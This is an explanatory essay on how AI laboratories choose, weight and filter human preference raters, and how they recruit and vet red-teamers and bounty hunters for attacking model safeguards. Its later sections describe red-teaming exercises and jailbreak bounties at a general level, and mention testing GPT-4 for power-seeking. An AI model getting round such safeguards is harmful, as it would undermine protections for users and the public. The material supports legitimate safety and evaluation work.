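OpenAI's held-out raters, whose judgments it hadn't used in training, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorized its trainers' quirks. The held-out raters hadn't taken OpenAI's entry test, yet they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. The test may still have selected people who were better at noticing sensitive content, which agreement doesn't measure, but it evidently wasn't necessary for finding raters who would agree with one another or prefer the new model.

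The experiment couldn't show that the model suited people from other social groups. Both sets of raters came from the same two suppliers, so they may well have had similar ages and nationalities. The result was also lopsided, with the original raters preferring the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons. This was largely because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, and most people want a chatbot to do what they asked, whatever their age or politics.

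A win rate can also hide disagreement on the few prompts where background matters most. In OpenAI's test set, about 11% of prompts asked for opinionated content and fewer than 1% asked for a moral judgment. If 5% of prompts divided social groups, a new group could reverse every verdict on those prompts and change the overall win rate by at most five percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wanted more research on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

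A stronger version would recruit held-out raters from groups missing from the original pool, compare two good models, and report the results for contested prompts separately. This would cost far less than rebuilding the whole training set, and would show whether a laboratory needed to do so.

### Quotas and weights

If a laboratory finds a problem, the simplest remedy is a quota, which sets how many people to recruit from each group. Petrova and colleagues recruited 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country, and collected roughly equal numbers of comparisons from each. Small groups made up a far larger share of the sample than of the population, so their preferences could be measured. For the overall ranking, the researchers adjusted the results to match census figures, so that a small group didn't count as much as a large one.

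That adjustment, called weighting, is standard in opinion polling. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 75 of 100 raters are under 35, but only 30% of the population is. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.30/0.75, or 0.4, and each older one a weight of 0.70/0.25, or 2.8. If 40% of the younger raters and 60% of the older ones find an answer offensive, weighting raises the overall share who find it offensive from 45% to 54%, turning a minority into a majority.

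After this correction, each older rater counts as much as seven younger ones, so a few careless or unusual older raters can sway the result. By a standard formula, these 100 weighted ratings are only about as precise as 48 ratings from a sample that already had the right proportions. In a pool like the one OpenAI surveyed, five people would represent everyone over 35.

Weighting also requires accurate information about each rater. Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that some crowd workers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy, and a rented account may show the details of its owner instead of the person using it. Even when the details are accurate, weighting by age and sex can't correct a pool that is unusual in its politics or in how much its members like chatbots.

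Another option is to make the rater's background matter less. Eckman and colleagues suggest more varied examples, feedback and training, which help raters apply the same standard. This makes sense when a company wants raters to follow its own policy, but it would defeat the purpose of asking for the public's opinion. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a cheaper method, in which raters are asked how they think most other raters would label an item. In one study this produced more consistent labels from people with strong opinions. It works only if raters know what others think, and a pool with few older members may guess badly what older people think.

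*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) suggests that asking an AI judge to play a member of a missing group doesn't work reliably, though it would be even easier. Telling a judge whom to represent tended to push all its ratings up or down, regardless of what that group thought. This helped on politeness because the judges' ratings had started out too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 from people. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judge's ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average, about what chance would produce.

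### Representative panels

A panel goes further than a quota because its members are chosen by chance. Sana and colleagues used the method that organizers use to select citizens' assemblies. They started with the PRISM raters and set targets for seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, to match US adults. They then used a lottery to choose among the panels that met the targets. The lottery gave people from scarce groups as high a chance of selection as possible, and gave people with the same characteristics the same chance.

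The researchers compared two ways of using this lottery. One drew a single panel of 145 people and trained models only on their judgments. The other kept everyone's judgments but weighted each person by their chance of being on a panel. Before weighting, both methods gave each rater the same total influence, no matter how many comparisons they had made. Equalizing influence this way would be useful at data companies, where people who can claim tasks at short notice supply much of the data.

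Sana and colleagues judged the models against 75 principles that an earlier project had gathered from a representative group of Americans. Models trained on weighted data followed these principles better than those trained on the full, unweighted pool. Models trained on the panel followed them best, even though using the panel meant discarding most of the data. The panel's advantage grew with model size, although the largest model had only eight billion parameters.

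I'm cautious about treating this as proof that panels work, because the researchers trained on only one panel and another might have done worse.

The panel also included people living outside the United States, because the targets covered characteristics such as age and religion but not where people lived. And the lottery matched each characteristic separately, so a panel that is half women and half over 45 could, in principle, consist entirely of younger women and older men, with no older women or younger men.

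PRISM includes a subset of raters meant to represent the United States, and models trained on that subset also ranked above those trained on the full pool or the weighted data. Recruiting representative raters at the start is simpler than correcting the pool afterward and may work about as well.

Neither approach settles which population a laboratory should match, and Eckman and colleagues leave open whether it should be the people who use a model or everyone it affects. A panel that matches the US census would leave out most users of a chatbot used around the world. The choice matters most if the laboratory wants the panel's verdict to have authority, since people outside the chosen population have no reason to accept it.

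### Legal limits on recruiting by group

OpenAI said in 2022 that it couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons, but Petrova and colleagues recruited people by age, ethnicity and political party. Their participants were in a short study, and the law may treat them differently from a company's regular workforce. A laboratory that wanted to use quotas for its main training data would need legal advice, especially if the raters worked for it for months.

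Weighting avoids part of this difficulty, because a laboratory can hire everyone who qualifies, pay them equally, and adjust only how much each judgment counts in training. It still has to ask raters about themselves, but many will answer voluntarily. More than 95% of Pei and Jurgens's participants filled in the demographic questionnaire.

OpenAI's survey had a lower response rate. It was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link answers to ratings. They could describe the pool's makeup but couldn't adjust the ratings to correct for it. A data company could solve this by storing raters' personal details under code numbers and giving the laboratory only the weights needed for the adjustment.

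## What happens to raters who disagree?

A laboratory can recruit a varied pool of raters and still end up with uniform data, because it often removes raters who disagree with the rest, gives their ratings less weight, or lets the majority outvote them. This does little harm if those raters weren't reading the answers, but if it happens because they hold a different view, the laboratory loses some of the variety it recruited them for. Many quality checks don't distinguish careless raters from those who hold a different view.

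### Five causes of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the research, traces disagreement to the material, the task or the rater, and separates random from systematic variation. Five causes of disagreement call for different responses.

| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Wrong answers to obvious questions | Remove the rater |
| Unclear instructions | Many careful people make the same mistake | Rewrite the task |
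| Different readings of a word | Each person is consistent, but they explain their choices differently | Rewrite the task |
| No settled opinion | A careful person's answer changes when the question comes back | Neither: allow "unsure" and give the rating little weight |
| Different values | Careful people still disagree once the instructions are clear | Neither: record both views |

Unclear instructions can make a careful rater look incompetent. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. Firing those raters would leave the confusing instructions in place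 for their replacements.

A less visible problem arises when raters interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three can pass a self-consistency check because each applies their own reading every time. To find this problem, a laboratory has to interview raters or look for questions on which groups differ unexpectedly. It can then ask raters about each quality separately.

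People with no settled opinion change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive at different times. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases there was probably no preference to measure, and that in 14 the rater had made one up on the spot. These judgments are interpretations, since nobody asked the raters. Still, a laboratory can leave greetings out of its preference data without assuming that people who rate them inconsistently are bad judges of medical advice.

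When careful people understand a question in the same way but still disagree, their values differ, as the three psychiatrists' did over reminding users that a chatbot isn't a professional. It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from values or from unclear wording. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model should encourage "a sense of brotherhood". The rule is vague, but anyone who makes it precise has to decide whose idea of brotherhood to use.

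In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common some of these causes are. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset whose public version had left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs and identified likely reasons, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. About a fifth of the pairs in each sample had an underspecified prompt, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", where one answer described being a database and the other behaved like one. Errors in the answers, factual or otherwise, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

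The researchers inferred these reasons from the text and agreed only moderately on them, so the percentages are rough. Still, most of the disputes look like matters of taste or wording, which better raters would not resolve.

### How a cutoff removes careful people

Suppose a laboratory asks raters whether chatbot answers are harmful and removes anyone who agrees with its researchers less than 75% of the time. On 70% of the answers, every careful rater agrees with the researchers 95% of the time. The other 30% are about how strictly parents should discipline their children. The researchers consider these answers harmless. Most raters agree with them 90% of the time, but a minority from a different tradition agree only 10% of the time.

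- Majority rater: 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% = 93.5%
- Minority rater: 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%

The minority raters fall below the cutoff although they are just as careful as everyone else. A majority rater who clicks at random on 40% of the items would score about 76% and stay. If the researchers also called 70% of the uncontested items harmless, someone who clicked "harmless" every time without reading anything would score 79% and stay too.

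A longer test usually helps separate good raters from bad ones, but here it makes the problem worse. A minority rater has about a 27% chance of reaching 75% by luck on a test of 20 questions in the same proportions, but only about a 2% chance on a test of 100.

The cutoff would improve the laboratory's agreement statistics. If the minority made up 20% of the original pool, two randomly chosen raters would agree on about 82% of items before the cutoff and 88% after it. On the contested items, the share of raters who saw harm would fall from 26% to 10% before anyone voted.

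A laboratory that only wants its own policy applied could defend the result, but it would do better to tell raters the policy first, since many minority raters could probably follow a rule they disagree with. If the laboratory wants to know what people think, it should score raters only on uncontested items. The minority raters would then get 95%, and the majority rater who clicks at random on 40% of items would get 77%. But the laboratory has to know which items are contested, and researchers who all share the majority's view may not notice the disagreement.

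In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested what happens with real raters, using DICES and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. They chose these because both still included answers from people whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers, who answer without doing the task properly. They scored each rater using three common methods. The first measures average agreement with other raters, using Cohen's kappa. The second, CrowdTruth, also relies on agreement but makes allowances for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer rather than follow a spamming habit. The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring raters, a few at a time.

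In DICES, 19 of the 123 raters were spammers, so a method that removed nobody would have classified 85% of people correctly. Kappa and MACE did better when they removed only a few people, with the best results at 2% to 4%. In the Mechanical Turk survey, no method beat removing nobody, although 40 of the 207 participants were spammers. Once the methods removed more than about 5% of raters, the average answers moved further from those of the honest raters.

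The methods failed largely because they target the wrong behavior. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer can often agree with other people, while an honest person with unusual views looks erratic. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using questions with known answers and records of how long people spend on the task.

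The finding comes from only two datasets, and the earlier researchers may have misclassified some of the spammers. But it gives laboratories good reason to be suspicious of any agreement filter that removes a tenth of their raters.

### How weighting has the same effect

Instead of removing people, a laboratory can let the reward model decide how much to trust each one. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common way to do this, which adds a reliability parameter, b, to the usual formula for preference comparisons:

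probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (reward of A − reward of B)))

If b is 0, the rater chooses between the answers at random. The larger b is, the more closely the rater's choices follow the rewards. The model estimates b from how often the rater picks the answer with the higher reward.

This works well if raters want the same things and differ only in how careful they are. Suppose the two groups from the cutoff example compare pairs of answers, with the same percentages, and the majority's choices have set the rewards. If b is 1 for a majority rater, the value that best fits a minority rater is about 0.39. A majority rater who picked at random on 44% of the pairs would get the same value, so b can't be used to tell a careful dissenter from a careless rater.

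The model also predicts a minority rater's choices badly. With b at 0.39, it predicts that the rater will pick the higher-reward answer on 76% of uncontested pairs and 70% of contested ones, but the true figures are 95% and 10%. A rater who consistently disagrees on one subject therefore appears in the model as moderately unreliable on every subject.

On a new pair of responses that the reward model scores equally, a minority rater's choice moves the scores only 39% as far as a majority rater's. If minority raters make up 20% of the pool, they have about 9% of the influence. A laboratory could still truthfully report that it had removed none of them and used all their ratings.

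Liu, Shi and Sun note that a single b is restrictive because a rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not others. Letting b vary by subject would fix this for a rater who knows chemistry but not law. It would make things worse for the minority raters, whose best-fitting b on the contested pairs would be −1. Their preference for an answer would then count as evidence that the answer is bad. If the laboratory didn't allow negative values, b would fall to 0 and their choices on those pairs would have no effect.

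A model can handle disagreement properly only if it allows for the minority raters having different rewards. Some newer methods fit a separate reward function for each person or group. The laboratory then has to decide whose rewards its chatbot should follow. Previously, the reliability parameter determined this without anyone noticing.

The effect can also grow over time. Some methods choose which rater to ask next and favor those with a high b. People who already have less influence would then get fewer questions.

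### Is removing inconsistent raters a correction?

A self-consistency check should be fairer than an agreement cutoff, since it compares people only with themselves. The best evidence on the effect of removing inconsistent raters comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts. They found that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts and shifted average ratings by about 13 points.

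The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To reach verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote. Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, compared with drawing from everyone. Removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to combine the two, since together they make 28 prompts. Even 11% is a lot for a safety dataset, especially since most users of the data would never hear how the raters were chosen.

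Whether the flips are corrections depends on what made the raters inconsistent. Less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings, with a strong correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments make harm ratings too permissive.

*PluriHarms* grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. It didn't measure inconsistency by asking people the same question twice. Because the prompts range from benign to harmful, ratings within a theme ought to vary. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt that mentions drugs, while another gives 15 to a question about recognizing an overdose and 95 to a request for a methamphetamine recipe. The second rater is making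 a sensible distinction but may be scored as more inconsistent. A filter that favored the first rater would teach a model to refuse the question about overdoses.

Some raters contradicted themselves. One gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a nearly identical request worded differently. On pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. A filter based on these pairs would be easier to justify as a way to correct errors, but there were only three pairs.

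Raters' backgrounds did little to predict who was inconsistent, so a laboratory couldn't screen out inconsistent raters in advance. By contrast, *PluriHarms* reports that traits such as education and experience of toxic content, together with the content of the prompt, help explain who disagrees. This fits the idea that disagreement is different from inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Until someone tests that, it would be safer to use repeated questions to find ratings that deserve less weight, and to remove raters only when they also fail easy questions.

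### Writing down the answer

If disagreement comes from unclear instructions, a laboratory can write better ones. Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work at Cisco, took this further than most in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Cisco needs consistent labels for filters that detect harmful conversations. For each category, they wrote a document with required elements, decision steps, borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long.

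They looked for the gaps by having AI models from different companies label the same conversations. When the labels differed, an AI traced the difference to a passage in the document and drafted a change, which a person accepted, altered or rejected. The documents eventually covered cases such as violent fiction with no real target and anger directed at the chatbot itself.

Given one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the models and the category. Given the long documents, several leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in one case disagreement fell by a factor of 57.

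Human raters benefited less than AI models from such detailed documents. Three people and three models used the same documents to label 392 conversations. On non-violent crime, a broad category that includes copyright infringement and computer hacking, the people failed to agree unanimously 30.1% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the models. On harassment, the rates were close, at 4.3% for the people and 3.8% for the models.

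Some of the human raters' errors came from how they approached the task. For example, they labeled a conversation as financial harm but not as non-violent crime, though it could be both. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category might prevent this. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the document excluded. A rater who did this may have forgotten the rule or disagreed with it, and the label would be the same either way.

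Raters whose labels match a written policy have shown only that they can apply it. Berlin and Swanda describe debating whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, then recording a ruling that everyone had to follow. This is reasonable for a company that wants one policy, but whoever approved the text has now made the value judgment, and the objections some raters would have had no longer appear in the data.

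Oesterling and colleagues tried to work out what rules raters already use. Asking people to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't say accurately why they chose a label, so the researchers listed features that a conversation might contain, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot changing the subject, and had an AI mark which ones each conversation contained. For each rater, they then found the simple rules that best reproduced the rater's labels, such as "unsafe if both of these features are present". Comparing these rules with ones fitted to experts' labels shows where the rater differs from the experts.

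In a test with AI raters, the researchers told one to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method detected the difference. Its rules reproduced the AI raters' labels with roughly 70% to 90% accuracy. The rules are less certain for people in the DICES dataset, because each person supplied only 350 labels and a rule might fit by chance.

Some DICES raters apparently considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting. Others disliked follow-up questions that kept a harmful conversation going. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so a laboratory that noticed these patterns would have reason to review its policy before blaming the raters.

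The method also showed differences between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot spoke warmly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups had rules that flagged some conversations the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to the majority's. However, the rules can only mark things as unsafe, so adding them always makes the policy stricter and wouldn't help a group that thinks the majority is too easily offended.

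### Majority votes, soft labels and juries

Even after vetting, raters who paid attention and understood the task will sometimes disagree, and the laboratory needs a way to combine their ratings. A majority vote keeps only the most common rating. A soft label records the percentage of raters who chose each rating, so a model learns to predict, for example, that 26% of raters will call a response harmful. In jury learning, the developer chooses which raters' predicted votes count.

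The table applies each method to one of the contested answers about disciplining children, with 80 majority raters and 20 minority raters. It assumes that the agreement cutoff removes the whole minority.

| Method | Result before the cutoff | Result after the cutoff | What the method loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | Harmless | How many people disagreed, and who |
| Soft label | 26% say harmful | 10% say harmful | Who disagreed, and why |
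| Jury with half its seats for the minority | 50% say harmful | No minority raters to model | Discussion between real people |

None of the methods can restore the views of people whom the laboratory has already removed.

When raters disagree, majority voting trains the model as if the answer were certain. Ali and colleagues got better results on toxicity by keeping every rating, though their training sets differed in size. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters were split as when they agreed, even after training on every individual rating. A single score per answer can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that some people love and others hate.

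The researchers therefore trained a model to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. They tested how often it ranked a pair of answers that raters disagreed about as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On MultiPref, the new model was right 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary reward model trained on majority votes. It was just as good at predicting which answer raters preferred, so keeping the disagreement had no obvious drawback, but 62% is too low to rely on for finding divisive answers.

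AI judges have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one that declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When raters were split over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge usually favored complying. A developer who chose a more cautious policy would therefore score lower for following it.

Another drawback of soft labels is that they count carelessness as opinion. If 20% of raters click "harmful" or "harmless" at random and the rest read the answer and consider it harmless, the label will show that about 10% see harm. A laboratory that uses soft labels needs good attention checks even more than one that uses majority votes.

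*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a developer who has to make a decision needs to know who disagrees. The paper's system learns to predict how a rater would rate a comment from the comment's text and the rater's past labels and social groups. A developer chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

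Jury learning, which models each rater individually, improved predictions most for the raters whose ratings a standard model predicted least accurately. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the standard model's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 moderators they analyzed chose far more varied groups than the original pool, with 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors. On average, their juries changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic, mostly where raters were already more divided than usual. The choice of jury therefore affects the decisions, but without an independent standard there is no way to tell from this experiment whether the new ones were better.

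The jurors are also simulations that can't discuss a comment or change their minds, and the people they imitate never see it. Predictions may be poor for people who resemble few raters in the data, and the system needs personal details that could leak. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could pick a jury to get the result it wants, or blame the jury for an unpopular decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would at least let outsiders challenge it.

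For most laboratories, soft labels are the easier improvement. Juries are worth the extra trouble when a decision mainly affects one group, as with harassment, and the laboratory is willing to defend its choice of jurors.

### Keeping the evidence

Outsiders can seldom check how a dataset's creators handled disagreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 rating tasks in research papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers often left out how much raters had agreed and how researchers had settled disagreements. Deleting data makes checking even harder. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered for their study, only two were still available with both individual answers and the answers of known spammers.

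A laboratory could keep the ratings of every rater it removes, stored under code numbers with the reason for removal. If it later finds that an instruction was unclear or that its own researchers were on one side of a real dispute, it can restore those ratings. Storing them costs much less than recruiting the same people again.

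## How are red-teamers and outside evaluators chosen and vetted?

Someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else may lose a job as a rater but may be the most useful member of a red team, because the aim there is to find failures that the others have missed.

Suppose each of ten red-teamers has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work in different ways, so that their chances are independent, the team has a 65% chance of finding it. If all ten try the same things, the chance stays at 10%. But variety can't always make up for a lack of skill. If it takes a chemist to recognize the flaw, each amateur might have only a 0.5% chance of finding it. Ten amateurs together would then have a 5% chance, so one chemist with a 40% chance would be a better choice.

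Red-teamers may see things that most raters don't, such as an unreleased model or, after a successful attack, information that would help someone build a weapon. A laboratory therefore has to decide whether applicants are trustworthy as well as skilled.

### Invited specialists

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since launching its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company puts a team together. Staff first decide which areas to test, based on early results, known problems and likely uses of the system, and then look for people suited to those areas. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model might seek power, while misleading images and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3. The right mix of professions, ages, countries and languages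 also depends on the system.

Some of these outsiders are individual specialists, while others belong to academic groups or to firms that sell red-teaming. They have found problems that OpenAI might not have thought to look for. For example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident.

What a team finds also depends on which version of the model it tests. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but not how the finished product will behave. The team can learn that by testing the released product, but by then users are already exposed to any flaws.

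Invitations mostly reach people a company already knows about, and its contacts may be narrow. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who red-team language models. None reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be natural partners. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest whose organizers invited 14 teams to enter AI systems as contestants. Two accepted, neither of them one of the nine startups invited. Another four teams came forward without an invitation.

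Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access to new models can give red-teamers an unfair advantage in research or business. It can also affect their independence, since anyone who benefits from that access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Anthropic's crowd of 2022

Anthropic used a much larger and less specialized team. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 crowd workers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. The researchers asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and let them choose their own topics. The workers produced 38,961 attacks.

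About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The researchers also estimated each person's ability from how harmful the model's replies were, and found that some people were much more effective than others.

The red-teamers who produced the most conversations weren't necessarily the most useful. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers filled different words into the same sentence template. A lab that kept only its most prolific red-teamers might keep those workers and lose someone who had found a single unusual flaw.

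Only 115 red-teamers answered a demographic survey. About 82% of them were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether red-teamers' backgrounds affected what they found.

The crowd's testing also had gaps. Nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, though they had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that didn't appear in the crowd's data. And when a model answered a question about explosives or drugs, the researchers didn't know whether the person asking had the expertise to judge the answer. They suggested bringing in specialist organizations for such subjects.

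That advice has become more important as models have improved. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more and more knowledge to judge how dangerous an output is and more effort to get past the safeguards.

### Bounties with screened entry

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find a certain kind of flaw. Software companies often open their bounties to everyone, but AI laboratories tend to screen entrants when the flaw could expose information about weapons.

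In the program described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new set of safeguards. All but six came through a public application page. Applicants described their experience and answered open-ended questions, and an AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored their answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic admitted those with the highest scores. Most already had experience getting around AI safeguards, and some hunted bug bounties full time.

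The participants sent in 113 reports of successful attacks. Anthropic counted 85 and excluded the other 28 because they weren't applicable, covered the wrong subject or had been replaced by a second attempt. There was only about one valid report for every five people invited, so many of them contributed little or nothing, as in the 2022 crowd.

Using an AI to score written answers is a reasonable way to judge effort and perhaps skill, but it is a weak test of ethics because a dishonest applicant can write a principled answer or have a chatbot write one. A record of finding flaws and reporting them privately would be harder to fake, though newcomers don't have one.

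OpenAI's application forms are short. For a July 2025 bounty on biological risks, OpenAI asked applicants for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan (OpenAI, 2025). For its 2026 bounties on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it asked for a name, an affiliation and experience (OpenAI, 2026). The company also invites people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). It offered $25,000 to the first person who could get past the safeguards on all five of its test questions with a single prompt.

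Cyber Security News (2026) reports that OpenAI would consider applicants with experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity, so they did not need to be biologists. This makes sense because getting past a safeguard and understanding the biology behind it are different skills. But someone who understands the biology still has to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

Asking for an affiliation helps a company confirm who someone is, and an employer or university has some power over its members. But asking for one may disadvantage independent researchers, who are among the people most likely to try something unusual.

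Everyone OpenAI accepts must sign a nondisclosure agreement. For both the 2025 bounty and the one on GPT-5.5, the agreement covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Keeping prompts and outputs secret is easy to justify, since publishing a working attack could help others misuse the model before the company fixes it. But covering all findings and communications goes further than safety requires. A red-teamer who believed OpenAI had ignored a serious flaw couldn't tell the public it existed, even without giving details.

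### Public exercises and security clearance

In 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took nearly the opposite approach and let any US resident aged 18 or over enroll in a red-teaming exercise. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three AI systems break their rules, for instance by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

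The exercise then served as an entry test for the next one. Humane Intelligence and a US government partner, which Kennedy and colleagues don't name, chose red-teamers from the 30 top scorers to test office software from four developers at a security conference that October. Choosing people this way is fairer than relying on résumés, because they qualify by doing the work, and the resulting team came from many backgrounds. But participants were supposed to produce as many violations as possible. If the scoring simply counted violations, it would favor someone who repeated one easy flaw over someone who found a rare and serious one.

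Developers can use an open call to recruit testers for a meal planner, but not for nuclear weapons risks, because US law restricts information about weapon design to people with a security clearance. The government grants clearances after investigating things like a person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. An AI company's own staff may be unable to tell whether a model has revealed a nuclear secret, because they aren't allowed to know it. Anthropic has therefore worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to assess its models for nuclear risks.

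A security clearance shows that the government trusts someone with secrets, but it doesn't measure skill at finding flaws in AI models. Requiring one also limits testers to people who can pass the investigation and are willing to go through it. The public must take the results largely on trust because the testers can't explain what they found. In biology and cybersecurity, much of the dangerous knowledge is unclassified, so laboratories can use a wider range of people under nondisclosure agreements.

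### Does the choice of people change what they find?

In the best direct test, Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a model. Software assembled each person's instructions at random, including which rule to make the model break, how hard to push and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which social group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks.

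Matching attackers to the group being targeted made no clear difference to how often they succeeded. They got the model to break the intended rule in 26% of conversations about their own group and 29% of those about other groups, a gap that could easily be chance.

It did matter whether the people who judged the conversations belonged to the targeted group. Members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The second figure is 30% in the paper's text, but 38% or 39% in its tables.) Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a remark by the user.

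A higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no independent answer to check it against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to judge it, which is a reason to give their judgment priority even when others disagree.

The result for attackers doesn't show that their background is irrelevant. Everyone followed detailed instructions, which may have left little room for personal experience. Success rates also measure only how often people found a flaw, so two groups could both succeed about a quarter of the time and find entirely different problems.

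*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people who had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able. The participants drew on discrimination they had faced to find ways to expose the same bias in a chatbot. The study had no comparison group of people outside the stereotyped group, so it can't show that they would have missed these biases.

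The study shows that vetting may need to protect red-teamers as well as the company. Of 117 volunteers, the researchers excluded seven who reported certain symptoms of trauma, and gave them information about counseling. Some of those who took part still felt stress or thought worse of their own group afterward, though the work also gave them a sense of agency. The screening was sensible, but it may have left out some of the people the stereotype had hurt most.

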